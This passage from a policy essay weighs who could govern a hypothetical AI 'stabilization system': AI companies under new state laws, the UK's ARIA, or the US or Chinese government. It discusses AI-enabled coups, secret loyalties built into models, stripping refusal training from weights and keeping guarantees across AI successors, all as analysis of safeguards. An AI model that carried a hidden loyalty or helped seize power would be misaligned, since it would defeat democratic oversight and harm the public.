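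The laws create some accountability. A California developer that breaks its own published framework faces penalties, so the state can hold a company to promises that used to be voluntary, although the company still writes them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) had anticipated such criticism, saying that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

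The difference matters for a system that a company runs itself. The risk procedures in OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. A company that kept a stabilization system in its own data centres could argue that much of the document did not apply to it.

The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The law's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Other laws would limit a stabilization system more strictly, since breaking into a rival's data centre is a crime in most countries, but those laws usually apply only after the break-in has happened.

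### The cryptography episode of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic chose to publish the details of two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use.

The later discoveries concerned cryptography that the internet already relied on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told US officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, and the administration asked the companies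 to pause. One fear among officials was that China might steal the work.

According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. In a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, sources said that all three had, with Anthropic pausing in October and Google in November.

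The public heard about the findings only in December. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move to newer forms of encryption, and three days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

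The companies handled this fairly well. They reported the weaknesses promptly and gave up research that could have brought them prestige. They also showed that rivals can stop the same work within weeks of one another when one authority asks them all to, which lends some support to Critch's view.

But nobody outside the companies and the US government had a say. Banks and power companies around the world rely on the same encryption, yet the joint statement mentions reporting the weaknesses only to that government. For months, a few people knew the encryption was weaker than everyone else believed. They may have been right to keep quiet, since an early announcement could have helped attackers, but no one else could check their judgement.

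It is also unclear whether the companies could have refused. The NSA is now considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman said on a podcast that this was "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and kept this largely hidden. American companies may therefore need some form of permission to deploy models after all, under unpublished rules.

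Others doubt that such restrictions can work. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters story, reports security expert Christopher Soghoian's objection that nobody can monopolize mathematical discoveries and that foreign companies will make them anyway. The account adds that cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own results if the US classified them. A company running a worldwide stabilization system with international staff would face the same risk, because its engineers' own government could bar them from the world model.

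A company that held a stabilization system would probably not remain its only authorizer for long. Its home government would want at least a veto and might take over the project.

### When the company changes hands

A company can change its owners or its rules while running the same system. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed who controlled the company and removed the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of two American states could demand conditions, but nobody represented users elsewhere. A stock market listing could change control again, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for one in 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's rights would survive. ARIA avoided this problem in part of its programme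 by excluding for-profit companies.

A buyer can hire away a company's key people without acquiring the company. In 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and licensed its technology. Character.AI kept its service and users but lost the people who had designed the system. If the grid operator's best engineers left in the same way, the company would still hold the keys, but it might no longer be able to update the world model or repeat the proof.

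Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would keep running and the buyer would get users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November.

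The auction worked as a form of succession because it kept the service running. But a US bankruptcy court's main task in such a sale is to get creditors a good price from a buyer acting in good faith, and it doesn't assess whether that buyer is the safest operator. The attorneys general could object on behalf of American consumers, but people in other countries had no assurance that anyone would protect their interests.

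Suppose the operator of the grid system goes bankrupt. Its most valuable asset might be its list of unrepaired security holes in 40 countries' grids, and a hostile government could bid for that list through a front company. The US government can block foreign purchases that threaten US security, but it has no duty to protect the other countries' grids. Those countries could ask the court to delay the sale, but during the delay their grids would get no new repairs, and they would have to keep paying the bankrupt company to guard the list.

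## Could a public research agency such as the UK's ARIA run it?

ARIA could help build a stabilization system, but its present legal powers would not let it run one for the whole world. Parliament created it to back risky research, gave it no authority over other countries' infrastructure, and let a British minister overrule it on national security grounds. ARIA has, however, made the most concrete attempt so far to design an operator for guaranteed-safe AI. In 2025 it offered £18 million for a non-profit to handle the most dangerous part of its programme, then cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. The evidence therefore consists of a statute, official guidance and a list of requirements that no organization ever had to operate under.

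### What the law allows

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a statutory corporation, a body that Parliament set up by law. The government modelled it broadly on ARPA, now called DARPA. Under the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA may conduct scientific research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and share the results, or support others who do these things. In its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy described ARIA as a new type of funding body and said the government had committed £800 million to it.

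The law allows ARIA to do more than provide funding. It can build prototypes, buy a stake in a company, and keep giving technical help after a product reaches the market. It can also work outside the UK. If an electricity company abroad wanted to test a verified controller at one substation, ARIA could probably run the trial.

ARIA would find it harder to run the controller for years in 40 countries. The Act gives it no mandate to operate infrastructure, at home or abroad, so its lawyers would have to argue that a permanent service counts as "exploiting" scientific knowledge. Even if they won, ARIA would have only the access that each country agreed to give it. It could not order a foreign power company to install a repair, or shut down a dangerous project in a foreign data centre, unless the other states gave it those powers.

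ARIA's tolerance of failure also suits research better than operations. The Act lets it give particular weight to the possible benefits of work that carries a high risk of failure, and the department expected it to achieve only a small fraction of its ambitious goals. That tolerance would be worrying in the operator of a power-grid system with a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a good reason to give that job to a separate organisation.

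### Who can overrule ARIA

The Secretary of State, the minister responsible for ARIA, appoints its chair and nearly all its other non-executive members, who must outnumber the executives. The chair appoints the executives, and the minister can block an appointment only on national security grounds. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. The minister can dismiss non-executive members on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. An elected government could therefore replace most of a failing board, whereas OpenAI's foundation would have to rely on directors who mostly also sit on the company's board.

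The minister can also direct how ARIA carries out any of its functions whenever the minister considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. The department's example is an order to stop an activity or a partnership, but the wording is broad enough to cover an order to do something. The Act does not require the minister to publish a direction or seek Parliament's approval for it.

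Suppose ARIA ran the grid system and found a software vulnerability that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was using to spy on a hostile state. GCHQ has said publicly that it sometimes keeps such vulnerabilities secret. The minister could direct ARIA to leave this one out of the weekly repair plan, and the other 39 governments might never find out. The system would still meet its specification, which does not count harm that the system merely fails to prevent.

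Outsiders would have trouble discovering such a decision. ARIA must send its accounts to the national auditor, and ministers must put its annual report before Parliament, but Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) acted for a journalist who sought details of ARIA's research grants under separate rules on environmental information. ARIA resisted, and Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) ridiculed it for claiming that the details were not "environmental information". The parliamentary ombudsman can investigate complaints about ARIA, but normally accepts them only through a British member of parliament, and a foreign power company would have no member to refer its complaint.

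The rules on succession are more reassuring. The minister cannot dissolve ARIA under the Act before 24 February 2032, although Parliament could abolish it sooner by passing a new Act. The minister must also consult ARIA first and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The dissolution order can provide for unfinished work to continue and for compensation to people who lose by the change, which is far more orderly than a bankruptcy auction. But the order can also transfer ARIA's property to "any other person", including property that ARIA could not otherwise have transferred. If the 40 countries had given ARIA details of their grids on condition that it never pass them on, the British government could apparently do so anyway.

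### The operator ARIA planned to fund

Dalrymple's programme was not designed for ARIA to operate anything itself. It had three parts: tools for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning to make those tools powerful, and applications in areas such as energy and transport. The dangerous part was the machine learning, in which a team would adapt the most capable AI models inside a secure facility and use them to produce narrower systems with proofs of safety. Only the narrower systems would leave the facility.

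In April 2025 Dalrymple offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months planning an organization that could do this. In June Dalrymple's programme issued a second call, offering a single £18 million grant for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The programme emphasized governance heavily because the same capabilities could do serious harm in the wrong hands. The organization would need a reliable way to decide whether to publish a result, license a product, give outsiders access to a model or release its weights.

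This would have been a laboratory that supplied products for other teams to deploy, so it was a much smaller undertaking than a stabilization system. But it would have held the hardware and the weights and decided what to release, which are among the hardest parts of an operator's job.

The organization had to be a non-profit based in the UK. For-profit companies could not apply to run it, and universities could not host it directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its governance and security standards. An AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. The non-profit's board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society at large.

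Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, equal to a fifth of ARIA's grant. Outside money would make the organization less dependent on ARIA, but could make it dependent on another funder. An AI company's affiliate could share its parent's brand and receive its funding. If the parent also supplied the AI models, the affiliate's separate board might find it hard to refuse the parent's request for an early release.

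### Nine questions about governance

ARIA did not prescribe a structure, and said in its April call that it did not know which would be best. Applicants had up to 40 pages to answer nine questions about the organization, compared with 10 pages for the technical plan. ARIA also kept the right to share one applicant's governance ideas with the others, so that good ideas from weak teams could still be used.

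| Question | What applicants had to explain |
|---|---|
| 1. Mission | The organization's mission statement |
| 2. Structure | The legal form, the board's powers, how to replace its members, and how to make essential features hard to change |
| 3. Money and inventions | Funding after ARIA, any financial returns, when to patent or publish, and how to keep inventions tied to the mission |
| 4. Security | What needed special protection, and how to provide it |
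| 5. Incentives | How to motivate staff, and how to get enough money and computing power without weakening governance |
| 6. Recruitment | How to hire leading scientists, engineers and a full-time chief executive |
| 7. Management | Internal roles, culture and location |
| 8. The UK | How to remain an asset to the country and keep most of the work and spending there |
| 9. Other countries | How to share safety information, allow worldwide deployment and avoid a race |

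Applicants had to design a procedure for selecting and replacing board members, and explain what would keep those members faithful to the charter. If directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, a funder cannot easily take over the board, but nobody can remove directors who have gone wrong. If ARIA or a minister chooses them, someone can correct a bad board, but foreign governments have less reason to trust it. Each of the grid system's 40 countries might also want a seat, and a board of 40 would be slow in an emergency.

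Applicants also had to show how they would make essential features, such as non-profit status, "as far as possible, immutable". OpenAI's restructuring is a good reason to ask for this. But a rule that nobody can change cannot be corrected if it turns out to be a mistake. For example, a charter that forbade anyone to move the weights out of Britain would make theft harder, but if a flood or a war put the British data centre out of action, the other countries could not legally start a copy.

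The question about inventions covered succession in the most detail. Applicants had to explain how they would keep the technology from ever leaving the organization and its original mission, whether through a restructuring, a successor, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. One of the legal forms that ARIA suggested, the community interest company, has an "asset lock". The lock stops the company from giving its assets away to private owners but generally lets it sell them at full market value, so it protects the value of the assets better than it protects control of the technology.

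But a perfect lock would strand the hardware, weights and keys if the operator failed. The operator would need an exception for rescue, a successor chosen in advance, and someone outside the organization to decide when the exception applied. None of the nine questions covered what would happen to the weights and keys if the organization became insolvent.

Applicants also did not have to say who, apart from the board and staff, could block a release or halt a system already in use. The minister could not have directed the non-profit, because the power to give directions applies only to ARIA's own functions. The minister could have told ARIA to stop paying, and ARIA could have attached conditions to the grant. That influence would have faded after 2027, since applicants also had to plan for independence from ARIA. By the time the technology was most powerful, the board might have answered mainly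 to its remaining funders.

### Testing the decision to deploy

ARIA planned for outsiders to examine the operator's decisions. In October 2024 Dalrymple offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from law, economics and the social sciences, for projects of up to 18 months. Another £1 million was to pay for later studies of the technology's effects on society.

Some of this work concerned the go/no-go procedure, which the operator would use to decide whether to deploy a system or publish a result. The teams could "red-team" the procedure, meaning they would try to make it fail before a real crisis occurred. For instance, they might tell the board in an exercise that its largest funder will leave unless it releases a system on Friday, before a check of the world model is finished. If the board gave in, the organization could change its rules. Such an exercise might have warned OpenAI's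 directors in 2023 that employees could get a dismissal reversed. The programme wanted procedures that the operator could write into its bylaws, so that a good test result would have some legal effect.

The call also covered how to choose acceptable risks. Nuclear and aviation regulators use graphs that plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. The 40 countries could likewise replace their single limit for the grid system with one that gets stricter as the number of deaths rises. They might tolerate an outage that kills ten or more people once in 1,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 or more only once in a million years. The graph would show where the countries disagree, though it would not determine whose tolerance counts.

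ARIA funded six teams, according to the list Dalrymple's programme published. The Institute for Law & AI worked on AI that follows the law, and the University of Warwick studied how to combine different people's preferences about safety. The AI & Democracy Foundation worked on public deliberation about specifications, and the Meaning Alignment Institute on better formal models of society. Researchers at Birmingham and the German centre CISPA studied how to check an AI system's safety without exposing private information. That would suit the grid system, because a government may want proof that a repair is safe without showing the security hole to 39 others.

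Only the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had a project specifically about how to govern organizations that develop advanced AI, and it appears not to have published a report on that project. The centre has since moved its advanced AI work to a new organization called Arq, as it announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The operator whose procedures these teams might have tested was never created.

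### How the plan ended

ARIA explained the cancellation in an interview with Dalrymple on 28 November 2025, though he said he had decided close to the 1 October application deadline. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. The April call had warned applicants that this might happen, but his reason was new. He now expected many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop to arrive soon without it, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

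Dropping the non-profit was a reasonable decision about a research budget, but it is harder to defend as a decision about governance. ARIA had excluded for-profit companies because it doubted their governance and security. It then dropped the non-profit because it expected the capabilities to be developed anyway, which in practice means mostly by such companies. The machine-learning work had become less necessary, but there were still reasons to want a trustworthy organization to control the results. ARIA could have kept a smaller non-profit to hold and govern models that others had trained.

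The cancellation also shows how quickly a research agency can drop a project. A few people cancelled the only planned operator in a handful of conversations. ARIA deliberately gives its programme directors this freedom, and applicants lost only some months of work. But if forty countries had come to rely on weekly repairs, they would need a long notice period and a replacement.

Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser after Ammann took over as director in 2026. Ammann said the programme had moved the £18 million to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof because AI had progressed faster than expected. The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure because, ARIA said, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. A secure facility protects much less if anyone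 can download such a model.

Cybersecurity replaced those projects. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for important software with machine-checked proofs of security. Three to six "blue" teams would build it in eight-week cycles, and an independent "red" team would try to break in during the seventh week of each cycle. ARIA would not appoint the same organization to both roles. The new call kept the idea of independent testing, but the testers will attack the software rather than the procedures of the people who decide whether to deploy it.

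The cybersecurity projects are due to finish by the end of November 2027, and the whole programme a month later. Under the old plan, the non-profit would have taken over maintenance of the programme's tools in August or September 2027. Ammann now lists the maintenance and governance of those tools as an open question. ARIA therefore has about a year left to find a successor for this free software, which is far easier to hand over than a stabilization system would be.

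### Benefit to the UK, or service to humanity?

The planned operator's board was to serve humanity as its sole mission, yet "benefit to the UK" was one of four criteria for choosing the operator. The Act also requires ARIA to have regard to the desirability of benefiting the UK, although this can include improving life "in the United Kingdom and elsewhere". The two aims are usually compatible, since a British laboratory that makes every country's grid safer helps both Britain and the world.

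Serving humanity and keeping the British government's goodwill can conflict when resources are scarce. Suppose attackers hit Britain and Kenya in the same week, and the operator has enough computing power to verify repairs for only one of them. A board that served humanity would compare how many people were at risk in each country and how badly an outage would hurt them. But if the board needed the British government's goodwill for its next grant, it would have a reason to start with Britain, and other countries would suspect it of doing so even when it hadn't.

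The House of Lords has already pressed ARIA on the national interest. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, then defended its partnerships with American investors and said that keeping science firms in the UK was "not only Aria's responsibility" (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026). That is a fair argument for a research funder, but it would be much harder to make to Parliament if ARIA were paying to protect foreign grids during an attack on British ones.

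ARIA has also drawn criticism from abroad. Thomas (2026), writing for the campaign group ETC Group, objected to its funding of research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Thomas says policymakers and civil society groups around the world were surprised to learn of the funding in 2025. ETC Group is a committed opponent of geoengineering, and funding research is very different from changing the climate. Still, the objection would be stronger against a stabilization system, which would affect other countries as soon as someone switched it on.

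Britain may have more influence as a host for negotiations than as an operator. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but that it needs the United States and China on board. ARIA's tools could be useful in an agreement on guardrails even if nobody trusted ARIA to run the system. The sociotechnical call required teams to publish their work and any software openly, so a government that distrusts Britain could inspect both.

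## Could the government of a leading AI power run it?

The United States or China could probably deploy a stabilization system worldwide, because each has the necessary computing power, money and security services. But both countries leave decisions about the use of force to very few people, other states would have no vote, and a rival might attack the project before it was ready. Neither government is known to have started such a project. The evidence comes from a design for a national AI project, research on how leaders could misuse AI, current policy, and nuclear weapons, which already give one person control over a system that could affect every country.

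### What the two governments control today

The US government reviews the most advanced AI models but leaves companies to build them. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified way to measure AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government may then vet these models for up to a month before release, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, though developers take part voluntarily.

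According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the administration finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that Congress needs to see the framework while considering its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models. "Voluntary" compliance may also not be optional in practice. When the NSA asked three companies to pause cryptography research that autumn, all three reportedly did.

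In late September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Days later Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump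 names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

The charter the force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may even let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

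The force could authorize a stabilization system quickly, since its leaders answer directly to the president. But no statute limits what it may decide, gives anyone a right of appeal, or requires the next president to keep it.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules do not cover systems that organizations develop and use without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a stabilization system that the state ran for itself. A national framework published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks, but it guides developers and does not restrain the country's leaders.

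### What a single national project would look like

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could take direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. The Defense Production Act might let the president compel companies to accept government contracts and reserve scarce chips for the project, though experts dispute how far the law reaches. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this, but sets out safeguards in case it does.

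| Body | Main job | Limit on its role |
|---|---|---|
| Board of civilian technical experts | Approves large training runs and the use of new models inside the project, with binding authority from Congress | Judges technical safety, not how the government uses AI against rivals |
| Internal audit team | Checks that staff follow the safety rules and looks for weaknesses in them | Investigates and reports, but does not approve models |
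| Risk-monitoring team | Estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage | Does not decide how much risk to accept |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | Works separately from the developers |
| President | Can order an immediate halt to training | Needs a designated person at the project to carry out the order |

The separation is meant to keep developers who want to go faster from distorting the evidence, since they have a reason to understate the danger or exaggerate a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

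Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. They would have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before training resumed. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, a government alert system created in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

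The board and the auditors would be only as independent as the president allowed. One model for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The auditors might work under a special inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening. Eight months later, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

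Even a fearless board would have little say over the most contentious uses of a stabilization system. If the president wanted to shut down data centres in another country, the board could ask whether the system would do so safely, but others would decide whether to attack. A mathematical proof of safety couldn't settle that decision either.

The geopolitics division would also prepare for an "internal coup", in which people inside the project try to use its AI to seize power. The response might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These measures could stop rogue engineers, but they offer little protection against a president, who commands the armed forces that would have to intervene. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a centralized project could concentrate power dangerously, but leaves the problem for other research.

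### How AI could free a leader from needing other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out, and parliament voted against the decree within hours.

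Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controls the systems no longer needs those people's consent. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys nobody else. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or government then installs. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than any other at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

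A national stabilization system could give a leader much of this power without any conspiracy. The leader would control one of the world's most capable AI systems, and its official purpose might include acting against people who resist it.

A verified specification could prevent some abuses. For example, the specification for the power-grid system could forbid any plan that cuts electricity to a parliament, a court or a polling station, no matter who requests it. A president could not then black out the legislature before a vote, because the plan would fail verification. Verification would also limit the harm from an AI with a secret loyalty, since the AI could only carry out plans that the specification allowed.

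But a president could get around that rule by leaving the security holes in an opposition city's grid unrepaired until its mayor gave in, since Dalrymple's sample specification ignores harm from inaction. A general ban on helping anyone seize power would be much harder to write, because the world model would have to represent who lawfully holds each office, which people often dispute during a coup.

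Obedience is far easier to specify. Engineers could require the system to carry out every order signed with the president's cryptographic key, and a checker could confirm each signature in a fraction of a second. A system proven to meet this specification would give the president a force that, unlike the South Korean soldiers, never hesitates. Verification can therefore protect a constitution or help someone overthrow it, depending on who writes the specification and who can change it.

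Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, both in the documents that define how models should behave and in government contracts. They want independent experts to test whether models follow those rules and to check the models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems. They advise governments against a single centralized project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

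Sharing access to a stabilization system is hard to do safely, since a system that can disable dangerous AI projects could also do great damage in a second group's hands. It would be safer to share power over the system's specification. Congress and the courts could each run a copy of the proof checker without having a copy of the AI, and the operator could be required to get their agreement before changing the specification.

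### Who could refuse an order?

The United States already gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the defense secretary has to agree, and the president may consult advisers but does not have to follow their advice. Officers confirm that the order really came from the president, and launch crews work in pairs so that no individual can fire a missile alone. These procedures stop unauthorized launches but do not let anyone veto a launch the president has ordered.

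Officers must refuse an illegal order, and General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would. But military lawyers review the standard strike plans in advance, which makes it hard for an officer to declare one illegal within minutes. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

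The usual argument for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that there might be only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. A stabilization system might also have to react quickly to an attack, but nobody needs to decide in ten minutes whether to activate it for the first time or rewrite its specification. Congress could reserve those decisions for itself and still let the president order an emergency halt. It would have to settle this in law beforehand, because an AI could eventually operate the system without a crew who could question an order, as Major Hering did.

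Congress has struggled to control the use of force even when people carry it out. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to report hostilities within 48 hours and normally to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves. Patell and Guest (2026) show in *Demonstrating Restraint* how administrations have narrowed it. Officials argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities", and that strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Both arguments would apply to a system that disabled a foreign data centre in an afternoon without troops.

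If the government wanted to hide its role, the rules for covert action would apply. Presidents normally have to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances they can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House interpret differently. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline and informing more committees.

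American courts can overrule a president, especially on domestic matters. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills after about eight weeks, so an AI company could reasonably hope to challenge a seizure of its models. A foreign owner whose data centre the government had disabled would have a much weaker case, because the courts usually leave military and foreign policy decisions to the president and Congress.

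China's institutions offer fewer opportunities to refuse. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The courts work under the Party's leadership. The national legislature has the formal power to remove the president, but in 2018 it voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. The officers best placed to object are also vulnerable. By January 2026 the authorities had investigated five of the six senior officers who joined Xi on the commission in 2022.

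The two countries differ even more in succession. An American president serves a fixed term, and authority over the whole executive branch passes to the successor at noon on a known date. The legal right to run a stabilization system could pass together with command of the people who hold its keys, which neither a bankruptcy auction nor ARIA's dissolution would guarantee. The disadvantage for foreign governments is that they have no vote in American elections, and the voters could choose a president who wanted a very different specification.

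Chinese policy may change less often, but Xi has no fixed retirement date and has not named a successor. Within a month of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, his designated successor, Hua Guofeng, had the unit that guarded the leadership arrest four prominent rivals, including Mao's widow. If a similar struggle followed Xi's departure, each side would have a strong reason to seize the system's keys first.

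### Would rivals let the project finish?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state came close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project to protect themselves. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks, then attack power plants and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect the threat to deter states from trying for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

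Other researchers doubt that deterrence would work so well. In a 2025 reply, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage requires a state to strike first, perhaps on poor evidence of what its rival is about to achieve. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that rivals could not reliably tell how close a project was to success, or be confident of stopping it.

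These objections make deterrence less likely to succeed, but rivals may well attempt sabotage anyway. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It delayed the nuclear programme without ending it, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A government building a stabilization system should expect at least covert attacks, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the geopolitics division also prepare for threats of nuclear strikes.

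The government could try to reassure its rivals instead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. Promises alone would not be enough. In their model, a government that wants to dominate others will keep a promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Powerful AI could make dominance so valuable that damage to the country's reputation, or even a large financial loss, would seem small.

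Spending money on a gesture of goodwill would not help either, because an aggressive government would pay for the same gesture. It has at least as much to gain as a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it finishes the system. Even a rival that trusted today's president could worry about the next one, or about how unrivalled power might change the current one.

Complete trust may not be necessary, though. A rival in the model weighs the harm from attacking now against the risk of waiting. If war would harm it a tenth as much as domination would, it gains by attacking only when it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that the United States will gain decisive power, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use that power to dominate others. The combined risk is 16%, so it attacks. If reassurance cut the second chance to 20%, the combined risk would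 fall to 8%, and the rival would do better to wait.

### Could a proof reassure them?

A checkable proof could provide some of that reassurance. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to dominate it and that no others are hidden from it. A proof could help with the first belief. Chinese engineers could run their own checker on an American certificate and confirm that, provided the world model was right, the certified system would never, for instance, disable a Chinese power station.

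Other countries would have to see the specification and the world model, which the United States might want to keep secret because they could reveal weaknesses in its grid. They would also need evidence that the data centre was running the certified system, because a proof about that system would not cover an altered version. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

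The proof would not cover hidden systems, so China might need to track a large share of the computing power in the United States, including the US government's, to rule them out. A safe system could also help scientists invent a weapon that works without AI, and the proof would not restrict how the armed forces used that weapon.

The guarantee may also be lost when AI systems help build their successors. The first system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee, and each later system could do the same. But nobody yet knows how to make such a rule last through many generations of AI. If it did last, it might preserve a badly chosen specification that people later wanted to correct.

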